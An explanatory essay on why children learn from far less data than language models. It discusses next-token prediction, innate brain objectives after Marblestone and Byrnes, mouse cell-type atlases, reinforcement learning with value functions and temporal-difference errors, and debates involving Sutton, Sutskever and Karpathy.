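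The argument is surely right about some things, since a model that knew only which words tend to appear next to each other could not finish an unfamiliar sum. Its weak point is the phrase "well enough", because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or depend on style. Suppose that knowing a certain fact about the world raises the probability of the correct word from 10% to 90%, but matters for only one word in ten million. Learning it reduces the average loss by about 0.0000002 nats. The case would still occur more than a million times in 15 trillion tokens of training text, which may be plenty, but only about ten times in a child's 100 million words. So the objective may well lead to knowledge of the world, but only with far more text than any person gets.

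GPT-2-small predicted web text better than the people Shlegeris and colleagues tested, but it surely didn't know more than they did about how the world works. A model can therefore be much better at average prediction than at understanding, and predicting text "well enough" to require understanding must mean predicting it much better than people do.

Text is also an imperfect record. Oh and Linzen note that most people probably know bananas are yellow from having seen them, and writers tend to leave out what every reader can see. Writers also make mistakes. If 60% of the texts on a subject repeat a popular error, and nothing in the context separates the careful writers from the others, a model minimises its loss by giving the error a probability of 60%. It may need to represent the truth to predict what careful writers say, but the objective doesn't favour the truth over the error when someone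 asks a plain question.

The reversal curse raises a different difficulty. In the experiments of Kitouni and colleagues, models predicted perfectly in the direction of training and scored zero in the other. They could therefore predict a fact perfectly without representing it in a form they could use for other purposes. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that these were small models trained on artificial data, and that varied text would force a model to use the same fact in many directions. But then the outcome would depend on the variety of the data as well as on the objective.

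Current language models can reason and use tools well enough to make the argument much more credible than it was in GPT-2's day. But they are not a clean test of it because, as Zhu notes, developers follow next-token prediction with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have their own objectives.

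## The hypothesis that evolution gave the brain many objectives

A language model usually has one objective for the whole network at each stage of training. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers suspect that evolution gave different brain areas different objectives, some of which become active only at certain ages. If they are right, children may need little data because these objectives direct them to learn useful things in a useful order.

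### How the idea developed

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain learns by improving its performance on objectives, much as artificial networks do. It also proposed that these objectives differ between brain areas and change as a child develops, and that learning takes place in an architecture already suited to the problems an animal faces. So the original hypothesis covered both objectives and architecture, and didn't treat them as competing explanations.

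One brain area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting what the eyes see. An area that recognises faces might start with a crude innate rule, such as two dots above a line, and use whatever fits the rule as its first training examples. Later, signals from areas that process social rewards could train it to tell facial expressions apart.

Marblestone and colleagues had two reasons to expect evolution to have given the brain many objectives. The first is that an objective that lets an animal learn a solution quickly may be easier for evolution to specify than the solution itself. A duckling inherits a tendency to memorise its mother's appearance, rather than a picture of her, and then uses that memory as a guide in learning other skills, such as foraging. The second is that sensory input contains far more patterns than an animal could use, and nothing directs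 a general learner to find the ones the animal needs, or to find them in the right order.

Adam Marblestone returned to the idea in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, where he describes a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. The model has an innate detector for moments when one thing sets another in motion, and it labels the likely cause as a hand. It also has an innate face detector, which locates the eyes. The model assumes that people tend to look towards hands, which lets it learn to judge where someone is looking. Each step provides the training labels for the next, so nobody has to label the pictures.

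The 2016 paper also suggests that evolution may have separated the brain's objectives from its learning rule. If all of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, uses the same rule, any improvement to the rule helps every area, while a change to one area's objective affects mainly that area. A rival view is that every area has the same objective, such as reducing prediction error, and that areas differ only in their inputs. Nobody has settled which view is right.

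Steven Byrnes has developed a similar idea into an account of the whole brain in his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. One post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Only the learning subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. It makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are innate.

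Byrnes compares these innate circuits to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines of a tax program that attach an extra form for companies in Texas. In the brain, one such rule would be that when the body is short of food, the brain should cause hunger, reward the cortex for getting food and reduce fertility. Some rules act on the body directly, and others send training signals to the learning subsystem. On this account, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning subsystems, and a squirrel learns to bury nuts while a person learns to seek status mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

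Marblestone, who now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, brought these ideas together in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suggested that AI researchers have neglected objectives because they like mathematically simple ones, while evolution may have built many complicated ones and switched them on at different stages of development. According to the interview's subtitle, the brain's secret is its reward functions, not its architecture. Marblestone was more cautious, calling the idea a personal hunch. He said that nobody knows what objective the cortex has and accepted that evolution may have changed the architecture too.

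### From a flinch to the word "spider"

A theory of innate objectives has to explain how people come to react to things their ancestors never encountered. The genome can't connect a fear response to the cortical neurons that represent spiders, because learning determines which neurons those are. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns the connection by predicting its own innate reactions. Marblestone explained this to Patel using the example of a spider.

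The process begins with an innate circuit. Besides the visual cortex, the brain has a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, with detectors that need no training. Mice seem to have a circuit there that makes them run when a dark shape grows larger overhead, as a diving bird would. In people, a small, dark object moving quickly towards the body, such as a spider, might trigger a flinch. The circuit doesn't distinguish spiders from similar objects, so a rolling olive could also set it off.

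Meanwhile, the cortex has learned a concept of spiders that links their appearance, their webs, pictures of them and the word "spider". At first, this concept is not connected to the flinch.

A third group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, connects the two. It receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a fraction of a second before it happens. Every moment, with or without a flinch, shows whether the prediction was right. The group strengthens its connections to cortical neurons that were active just before a flinch and weakens its connections to those that were active when no flinch followed.

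A simple squared error can illustrate this, though neither Byrnes nor Marblestone claims that the brain uses this exact formula. Let *y* be 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't. Let *cᵢ* be the activity of cortical input *i*, and *wᵢ* the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction and its loss are

*ŷ* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* and *L* = (*y* − *ŷ*)².

Under the usual learning rule with a step size of 0.25, each connection changes by 0.5 × (*y* − *ŷ*) × *cᵢ*. Suppose there are only two inputs, one active when the person thinks of a spider and one active in the kitchen, and both connections start at zero.

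| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Spider connection afterwards | Kitchen connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider runs at the person in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider runs at the person in the garden | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

After four events, the predictor relies mostly on the concept of a spider. Now a friend in the garden says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the concept, and the predictor outputs 0.75. If any prediction above 0.6 causes a flinch, the person flinches without having seen a spider.

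What happens next depends on a detail that the example leaves open. If only the innate detector counts as the correct answer, then *y* is 0, and one false alarm halves the spider connection to 0.375. People would then soon stop reacting to warnings. If the flinch itself counts, the predictor causes the event it predicts and confirms its own mistake, so a false fear might never fade. Real fears behave like neither extreme, which suggests that the real circuit is more complicated. Byrnes does add to it in a later post, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, where a feedback loop lets the predictor anticipate events minutes away, such as a meal. (TD, or temporal-difference, learning is a way of training a value function.)

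Byrnes calls predictors of this kind "Thought Assessors" and thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different innate signal. Marblestone's examples include being about to taste salt, being about to laugh and talking to a friend. In Asterisk he describes how laughter might develop. Babies laugh when they detect a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor trained on that reaction could learn to respond to increasingly abstract cases, such as a joke about an awkward dinner.

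The mechanism is plausible and shows how a few innate reactions could spread to a very large number of learned concepts, but it doesn't explain why people form those concepts from so little data. In the table, four events are enough only because the cortex already represents a spider in the garden, a spider in the kitchen and the word "spider" in the same way. Patel asked how the predictor could respond to a spoken warning if it had learned only from real flinches. Marblestone replied that the learning subsystem is a powerful algorithm that can generalise. This assumes much of what we want to explain. The same predictor, attached to the internal states of a language model, might also learn from a few examples, but the model would still have needed trillions of words to form the concept.

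Built-in objectives could still reduce the data needed to form concepts by directing attention to the right things early, as in the model that learned about hands. The cortex may also have a better objective of its own.

### Predicting any input from any other

Marblestone suggests that each area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. He calls this "omnidirectional inference" and describes it as one possibility among several. For example, a person could use the same knowledge to predict a crash when they see a glass falling, or to infer that a glass has fallen when they hear a crash from the next room. The inputs could include the body's reactions, so the cortex might also predict a racing heart or a laugh.

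Marblestone and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2016. They argued that each sense can provide training signals for the others, because a learner can predict a sound from what it sees and then listen to check. It can also learn by predicting the right half of a scene from the left half, and neither method requires a teacher or a reward.

The difference from next-token prediction is easy to state in symbols. For a sequence *x*₁, …, *xₙ*, next-token prediction trains a model on

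*P*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

at each position *t*. Omnidirectional prediction covers *P*(*x_B* | *x_A*) for any two separate sets of inputs *A* and *B*. Each input can be given, asked for or ignored, which makes 3ⁿ combinations, and 2ⁿ of these ask for nothing. With twenty inputs there are therefore about 3.5 billion possible questions, while next-token prediction trains directly on twenty. A language model can still learn to answer many of the others. Marblestone notes that it can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence if the whole sentence is in its prompt, but this is something it has to pick up indirectly.

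No learner could practise billions of questions one by one, and Marblestone sees two ways around this. One is to train an ordinary network to fill in a varied selection of gaps. Patel suggested this, asking why developers couldn't train a model to map every token to every other, across video, sound and text, and Marblestone answered that this may be the way. The random masking that Kitouni and colleagues tested already comes close to this for text. But the network may do badly on kinds of gap it never practised. Marblestone gives the example of a model that has learned to fill in the centre of a picture but not the left-hand side.

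The alternative is to learn how well whole combinations of inputs fit together. An energy-based model, which LeCun has long favoured, gives every combination *x* a number *E*(*x*), called its energy, and treats low-energy combinations as more likely, with *P*(*x*) proportional to e^(−*E*(*x*)). To answer a question, the model holds the known inputs fixed and searches for values of the unknown ones that give a low energy. The missing inputs don't have to be specified in advance. But the search is slow because it usually involves trying many candidates, whereas people recognise what they see within a fraction of a second. Marblestone concludes that the brain must do at least some of this work with quick, trained responses.

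These two versions would explain the human advantage differently. If a wider selection of gaps is enough, the important difference is the objective, and developers could copy it with existing networks. If the brain searches for a good fit each time, it also computes answers differently, and perhaps uses a different learning rule. Marblestone told Patel that these questions are "all commingled", because nobody knows whether the cortex uses anything like the standard learning rule or how its areas connect.

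Omnidirectional prediction would avoid the reversal curse, and in principle it would let a learner get more from each experience. But a wider objective doesn't always reduce the data a learner needs, because it divides the training among more kinds of prediction, as it did with the invented biographies of Kitouni and colleagues. Whether it helps depends on how much the different predictions have in common, which no one has measured for the cortex.

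Byrnes agrees that predicting sensory input is a very large part of what the cortex does, and thinks it provides far more information than rewards do. He also explains why prediction can't be the brain's only objective. Someone who predicts that she will sing and then sings has made a correct prediction, and so has someone who predicts that she will dance and then dances. Prediction error is equally low in both cases, so something else has to make some actions better than others.

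Learning in the brain, as this theory describes it, therefore differs less from a language model's training than the interview's subtitle suggests. In both cases, the learner gets most of its information from predicting raw input, and a smaller amount of feedback shapes what it does with that information. According to Byrnes, the main differences are that the brain's innate signals are far more varied and are present from the start of learning.

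### What the size of the genome shows

Patel argued for the hypothesis from the size of the genome. If evolution were like pretraining, he said, one would expect it to pass on a lot of information, but the human genome is only 3 gigabytes. A reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take very little space. Evolution could therefore have made people efficient learners by passing on good objectives.

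The genome is even smaller than Patel said. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because there are four possible bases, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Three gigabytes is the size of a text file that uses a full byte for every letter. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, since cells need many genes to obtain energy, remove waste and divide.

A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 12.5 terabytes to store even one bit per synapse. The genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so it can't list the strength of each connection separately. It could still set starting weights by general rules, just as it builds billions of similar cells without a separate plan for each. The calculation rules out only inherited weights that no short rule could generate.

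The argument does much less to support objectives over the alternatives, because learning rules and architectures are also compact. The learning rule for ordinary networks fits on one line. Marblestone himself points out that a transformer with eight layers takes hardly more code than one with three, because the programmer only has to repeat the same layer. We would expect a small genome whether evolution had found a good objective, architecture or learning rule, so we can't infer from its size which one evolution found.

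The same problem arises with the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. Marblestone says the few genes involved could have added the equivalent of more layers in a neural network or adjusted the reward function. He leans somewhat towards the view that changed social instincts made a large cortex more worthwhile, because an animal that can learn from its elders gains more from being better at learning. This is possible, but it makes the cortex's size part of the explanation too.

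It is also doubtful that a reward function takes only one line. A programmer can write "if a face is smiling, add one" because code that recognises faces and smiles already exists, but the genome has to specify the detector as well. Later in the interview, Patel remarked that the steering subsystem would need a visual system that many separate reactions could use. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated and took it as a reason to think that much of the genome's information about the brain goes into the steering subsystem. So reward circuits may be compact compared with 100 trillion synapses, but in Marblestone's view they take more genetic information than the cortex does.

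### Cell types in the mouse brain

This last claim has some direct evidence. In 2023, *Nature* published four atlases of cell types in the mouse brain (Langlieb et al., Yao et al., Zhang et al. and Shi et al.). To make such atlases, researchers measure which genes are active in individual cells, group cells with similar activity into types, and map where each type occurs. Chen and Macosko (2026) review the results in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* and argue that they reflect Byrnes's two subsystems.

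The atlases contain thousands of types of neuron. The greatest variety is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus, and a region called the pallidum, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. This surprised many neuroscientists. In 2004, Richard Masland, who studied the cell types of the retina, estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 cell types. But different areas of the cortex turned out to have largely the same types in somewhat different proportions, while most small regions of the brainstem and hypothalamus have types of their own.

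Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law. If *N* is the number of neurons in a region and *T* the number of types, then

*T* = *k* · *N*^*a*,

where *k* and *a* are constants. They report that the exponent *a* is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem. To see what this means, suppose that *a* is 0.2 in one and 1.2 in the other (invented values). A region with twice as many neurons would then have only 15% more types in the learning subsystem, but 130% more in the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko infer that the learning subsystem grows by copying a standard unit, and the steering subsystem by adding specialised circuits.

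Marblestone told Patel that an innate circuit might need its own cell types because two neurons that have to connect without learning need a way to recognise each other, most likely through molecules on their surfaces. A circuit for flinching at spiders and a circuit for tasting salt therefore need cells with different active genes. The cortex can use a few standard cell types because learning sets the strengths of their connections later.

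The atlases are good evidence that evolution put a lot of specialised wiring into the steering subsystem, but much weaker evidence that this wiring makes learning efficient, because many innate circuits don't train anything. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway. The retina also has dozens of cell types, and they process images. Nobody has worked out what share of the steering subsystem's cell types sends training signals to the cortex.

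The interpretation is also not independent of Byrnes. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for helpful conversations. The pattern itself doesn't depend on Byrnes or Marblestone, since several teams found it.

Other experiments connect steering circuits more directly to motivation and learning. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching or nausea. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations. This evidence supports the claim that a brain can have many separate training signals, but it doesn't show how much those signals reduce the experience needed for learning.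 Flies also learn far less than people do, even with this many signals.

Byrnes himself doesn't think that most innate drives are necessary for intelligence. *Two subsystems* lists only a few that might be: curiosity, perhaps a tendency to attend to things such as faces and speech, and some help in setting up the learning subsystem. He leaves out social instincts, disgust and the fear of spiders, partly because some people who seem to lack the usual social instincts still understand the world well. If he is right, many of the drives in the steering subsystem explain what people want but have little to do with how fast they learn. Marblestone similarly conceded to Patel that language models show a learner can acquire language without eye contact or social drives, at least from a different starting point.

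### Disagreements about the division

Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain", an old theory in which evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers. Byrnes accepts the criticism but says it doesn't apply to his division, because he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch and thinks both subsystems are ancient. This seems to answer the objection about evolutionary history, but it doesn't establish that the cortex starts without useful content.

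One of Byrnes's main pieces of evidence is that the brain has two systems for processing the senses. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this as an example of clumsy design, left over because evolution can't plan ahead. Byrnes argues that an animal needs both systems, because an innate reaction requires a detector whose meaning is fixed from birth, while learning about one particular tree requires a system that can discover new patterns. His argument shows that having two systems would be useful, but they could still be left over from earlier evolution.

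The cortex's architecture or starting weights may deserve some of the credit that Marblestone's hunch gives to objectives. Marblestone and colleagues cite a proposal by James DiCarlo and others that some computations in the visual cortex are in place before learning begins. Marblestone also told Patel about the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who has ideas for vision systems that need less training because their architecture assumes that objects are bounded by surfaces, which can hide one another. Patel raised Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the number of neurons rises faster with brain size in primates than in rodents, and Marblestone accepted that this might mean the primate cortex itself had improved.

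György Buzsáki's objection goes further. As Marblestone reports it, Buzsáki thinks researchers should study the brain first and develop new concepts from what they find, rather than look in the brain for concepts taken from psychology and AI. If he is right, "What is the cortex's objective?" may not be a well-formed question. Marblestone thinks some research should follow Buzsáki's approach, but he expects the vocabulary of AI to work reasonably well, since it has already helped to explain some signals in the brain.

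In Asterisk, Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". He wants researchers to map the connections in a whole mouse brain, in the human steering subsystem and in the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He estimates that this would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. The maps could show how many kinds of training signal there are and which brain areas receive them. Researchers would also have to train learners with and without these signals to find out how much data the signals save.

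## Learning from rewards and from one's own actions

After pretraining, developers train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards given to its own output. These rewards are based on human preferences or on whether an answer passes a check. An animal acts and learns from the results all its life, while a model does so only after it has read trillions of words by other people, and usually stops before the public starts to use it. Several well-known AI researchers think this difference matters a great deal, though they disagree about why.

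### The stages of training

Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p* over a huge body of text. Most developers then fine-tune the model with the same loss on a much smaller set of good answers. Both stages are supervised learning, in which every example comes with the output the learner should have produced.

Training on preferences has a different objective. People compare two answers, *a* and *b*, to the same question, and developers train a second network to give the preferred answer a higher score *r*. If people preferred *a*, the loss is

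−log [1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))].

This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when *a* is one point ahead. The language model then writes its own answers, and training raises their average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For questions with checkable answers, developers don't need the second network. The reward is 1 if the final number is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average reward.

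A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, while pretraining provides a correction at every token. A model also learns nothing from such rewards until it sometimes succeeds. A network that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Pretraining makes success common enough for the model to learn from rewards.

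Few developers publish how they divide their computing power between the stages of training. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of processor time to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. That is 5 to 6% of the roughly 2.7 million hours it used to pretrain the base model. For V3.2, released that December, it reported that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining did. xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, but gave no breakdown.

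Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that companies were spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He based this on what people say on Twitter, a source that *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) fairly calls vague. Reinforcement learning's share of computing power has clearly grown, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for the leading models of 2026. Such a figure would also overstate how much the models learn from rewards, because much of the computation goes into writing out long attempts that each end in a single score.

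### Which step deserves the credit

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in four steps. It sets the problem up properly, makes a mistake in the second step, corrects it in the third, and finishes in the fourth. The answer is right, so the reward is 1, but that reward doesn't show which steps training should make more likely.

The simplest method gives every step the same credit. If the model usually solves half of such problems, the reward is 0.5 better than expected, and training strengthens all four steps, including the mistake, in proportion to that 0.5. Sutskever told Patel that in current practice the model may take thousands of actions, and the final score then becomes the training signal for each of them.

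A value function offers a way to treat the steps differently. Write *V*(*sₜ*) for the estimated future reward in the situation before step *t*, and *rₜ* for any reward that the step brings at once. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = *rₜ* + γ*V*(*sₜ*₊₁) − *V*(*sₜ*),

where γ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 here. It measures how much the outlook improved or worsened during the step. Suppose the estimates before the four steps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

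| Step | Value before | Value or reward after | Credit from outcome alone | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Make a mistake | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Finish | 0.8 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The errors add up to 0.5, the amount by which the result beat the first estimate, but each error applies to a single action. Training therefore makes the mistake less likely and strengthens the repair more than any other action. Training also uses these errors to improve the value function, moving each estimate slightly in the direction of its error. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate before the mistake falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

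With enough attempts, credit based on the outcome alone averages out to the right value. If an attempt containing this mistake succeeds 20% of the time, the mistake receives +0.5 in a fifth of cases and −0.5 in the rest, for an average of −0.3. This average equals the temporal-difference error, but a single attempt gives a very noisy estimate of it. About 16 attempts with the mistake would reduce the uncertainty to a third of the effect. If the mistake lowered the chance of success only from 50% to 49%, the same relative precision would take more than 22,000 attempts.

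This agrees with Sutskever's concession to Patel that a learner without a value function can do everything a learner with one can, only more slowly. So value functions may explain sample efficiency, but they are a weaker explanation for generalisation.

Value estimates also have to be accurate. If the model doesn't recognize that its second step was bad and estimates the value after it at 0.7, the mistake gets a credit of +0.2. Patel pointed out that, according to DeepSeek's paper on R1, it may be hard to learn the value of half-finished reasoning, because a model can pursue a wrong idea and then turn back. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning and that he expected value functions to come into use. PPO, the method OpenAI used for preference training in 2022, already includes a value function, though DeepSeek dropped it in the simpler method behind R1. Marblestone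 therefore overstated the case when he told Patel that language models have no value functions at all.

There is good evidence that brains compute something like δ. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reviewed recordings from monkeys in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). When juice arrived unexpectedly, dopamine neurons fired in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the burst moved to the signal and the juice had little effect. If the juice did not come, firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. The formula gives the same pattern, with δ equal to 1 − 0 = +1 for unexpected juice, 1 − 1 = 0 for expected juice, and 0 − 1 = −1 for missing juice.

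The recordings make it likely that brains learn from changes in expected reward, but they don't show that this is why people need so little experience. Other mammals have the same kind of dopamine signals and don't learn to talk. AlphaZero also had a value function and still needed about 40 million games.

### Whether copying people is a bad start

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn the wrong thing from the start. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's September 2025 interview, he said that a model learns what a person did in a situation, while an animal learns what happened after its own action. Pretraining has no goal beyond matching the text, so in his view nothing makes one reply better than another. He concluded that pretraining can't even supply useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and there must be something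 to check the guess against.

Patel answered that next-token prediction is a prediction and that training corrects it. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This seems only half right, because text also records what followed people's actions, and a model in pretraining has to predict that too, although it can't influence those events. Sutton's argument is stronger once the model is talking to users. If a user says something surprising, the model can take account of it for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change.

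In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel returned to the argument and called imitation "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. He is nearly right mathematically. If a model got a reward of 1 for guessing the next token and 0 otherwise, the average correction would be the one from imitation multiplied by *Q*, the probability that the model already gave to the right token. When *Q* is one in a thousand, learning from the reward is a thousand times slower. Imitation is faster at the beginning because the learner sees the right answer without having to guess it first, which is a good reason to begin with imitation before training on rewards.

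Sutton doesn't rule this out in principle. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to those who rely on learning and computation. In 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, had no objection to any amount of pretraining. He said they disagree with the field because the model stops learning afterward.

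Another dispute is whether people learn by imitation at all. Patel thought it obvious that children copy the words they hear. Sutton replied that infants mostly try things and see what happens, and that supervised learning doesn't occur in nature. To explain why, he and Javed told Sequoia Capital that a child can hear the word "Paris", but nobody can show her which muscles to move. An adult's exact movements would make the wrong sound in her mouth, so she has to find her own by trial and error. For a language model, in contrast, the example is itself the required output, a string of tokens.

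This difference is real, but imitation still has a large role. The child needs to hear the adult's word to know which sounds to try for. Patel's other example, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, was seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that no one could work them out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with squirrels. It may be sensible to study those shared abilities first, but an explanation of why children learn language from so few words can hardly leave out imitation, which squirrels lack.

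### Where the rewards would come from

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards that come from the environment. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without waiting for its effects. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe after only reading it, whereas a reward from the environment could be based on a report from someone who ate the cake. An agent that learns from the expert's scores can never find a good recipe that the expert would reject.

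The paper's main example of what learning from experience makes possible is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with around 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but poor evidence that experience reduces the amount of data a system needs, since AlphaProof needed a thousand proofs of its own for each one it received. People's advantage is that they learn from less data, which the paper's claim about how far a learner can go does not address.

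Such an agent would also learn from more than rewards. Patel asked whether reward carries too little information to explain everything a new employee learns on the job. In reply, Sutton described an agent with four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception system that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action leads to. The agent learns this model from everything it senses, and reward is "a small, crucial part" of the model. Sutton's view is close to that of Byrnes, who also thinks that prediction provides most of the information and reward gives it direction.

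It is less clear which signals should count as rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could choose and combine them to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture if the user became dissatisfied. Deniz, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how such a network would choose its signals or settle conflicts between them. If a hard training plan improves someone's heart rate but ruins her sleep, the agent needs a way to weigh one against the other, which the measurements don't provide. In animals, evolution settled many such conflicts through innate circuits.

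The blogger thogiti raises a more basic objection in *The Trap of the Three Buckets*. If curiosity, imitation, shame and the wish to reduce uncertainty all count as rewards, then calling them rewards explains nothing. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns from the pain that the event matters, but the pain alone doesn't give her the general idea of heat she needs to be careful with candles and irons too. The objection applies to any theory that explains human learning by richer rewards. To answer it, a researcher would have to name particular signals and show how much data each one saves.

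### What people bring to the task

Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function built in by evolution. He described to Patel a man whose brain damage had left him without feelings. The man spoke well and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also mentioned teenagers learning to drive, who can tell how badly they are doing without a teacher scoring them. He thinks emotions may be useful in so many situations because they are simple.

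The case of the man without feelings supports a link between emotion and choice. It is much weaker evidence about learning, because the man could still solve puzzles. Sutskever recalled the case from his reading and was cautious about what it showed. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people do, and he considers value functions less central.

He allows that evolution may have given people an excellent start in sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that people may "just have better machine learning, period." The argument has some force, but new skills can draw on old ones. A child learning geometry, for example, already has a sense of space that evolved long before geometry existed.

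Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, gives evolution a larger role. His essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to Sutton's interview. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agreed that people make many choices at every stage of training a language model, but was unconvinced by two examples used to support learning purely from experience. The first is AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch, but Go is a closed game with fixed rules. The second is animals, but they don't start from scratch, because evolution has already shaped their brains. He therefore regards animals and language models as products of different processes. Models come from imitating what people have written, and he calls them ghosts. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts might be to animals what planes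 are to birds.

If Karpathy is right, comparing a model's pretraining with a child's first years leaves out most of what made the child a good learner. However, the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like a trained network's weights. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, also reports that Karpathy thinks animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't involve intelligence. That is debatable. Marblestone told Patel that the basal ganglia, where the brain seems to do its simplest learning from reward, might select mental actions as well as movements, such as whether to release a memory.

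Sutton doesn't blame poor generalisation mainly on the objective. He told Patel that the standard learning rule solves the problems a network is trained on, but that nothing in the rule favours solutions that carry over to other problems. He thinks that when a network generalises well, it is because researchers tried many designs and kept the good one. Training on something new can also destroy what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

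Sutton's remedy, which he described to Sequoia Capital, changes the learning rule. Each connection would have its own step size, itself learned from experience, so that new examples would barely move most of the connections that store old knowledge. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights, to replace the variety that ordinary training uses up. He and Javed expect this to work best in a model trained that way from the beginning, but they haven't yet shown it at the scale of a leading language model. Still, Sutton and Sutskever, two of the most prominent critics of current training, both look for the source of people's better generalisation outside the reward.

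### Why acting differs from watching

A learner that acts can find out things it couldn't learn just by watching. Suppose a child sees an electric kettle every morning. A small light comes on and the water boils, but only when someone presses the switch. The light might heat the water, or the switch might control the light and the heater separately. Both theories predict exactly what she sees, so watching for more mornings wouldn't help her choose between them.

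Now she settles the question with one action, taking out the bulb and pressing the switch. If the light heats the water, the kettle stays cold, and if the switch controls both, it boils. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, *P*(boils | light off) is the chance of boiling on mornings when the light happens to be off, and *P*(boils | do(light off)) is the chance when someone has disabled it. If the switch controls both and somebody presses it every other morning, the first is 0 and the second is ½. The child can learn the first number from passive data, but she needs the second to know what the light does.

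Acting also lets a learner choose the most informative test. Suppose a heater turns on at some unknown setting on a dial numbered 1 to 1,000. A child who tries the middle setting, then keeps trying the middle of the remaining range, finds the exact point in about ten tries. Someone who watches other people turn the dial at random would need about 1,500 observations on average, because she has to see both the lowest setting that turns the heater on and the setting just below it.

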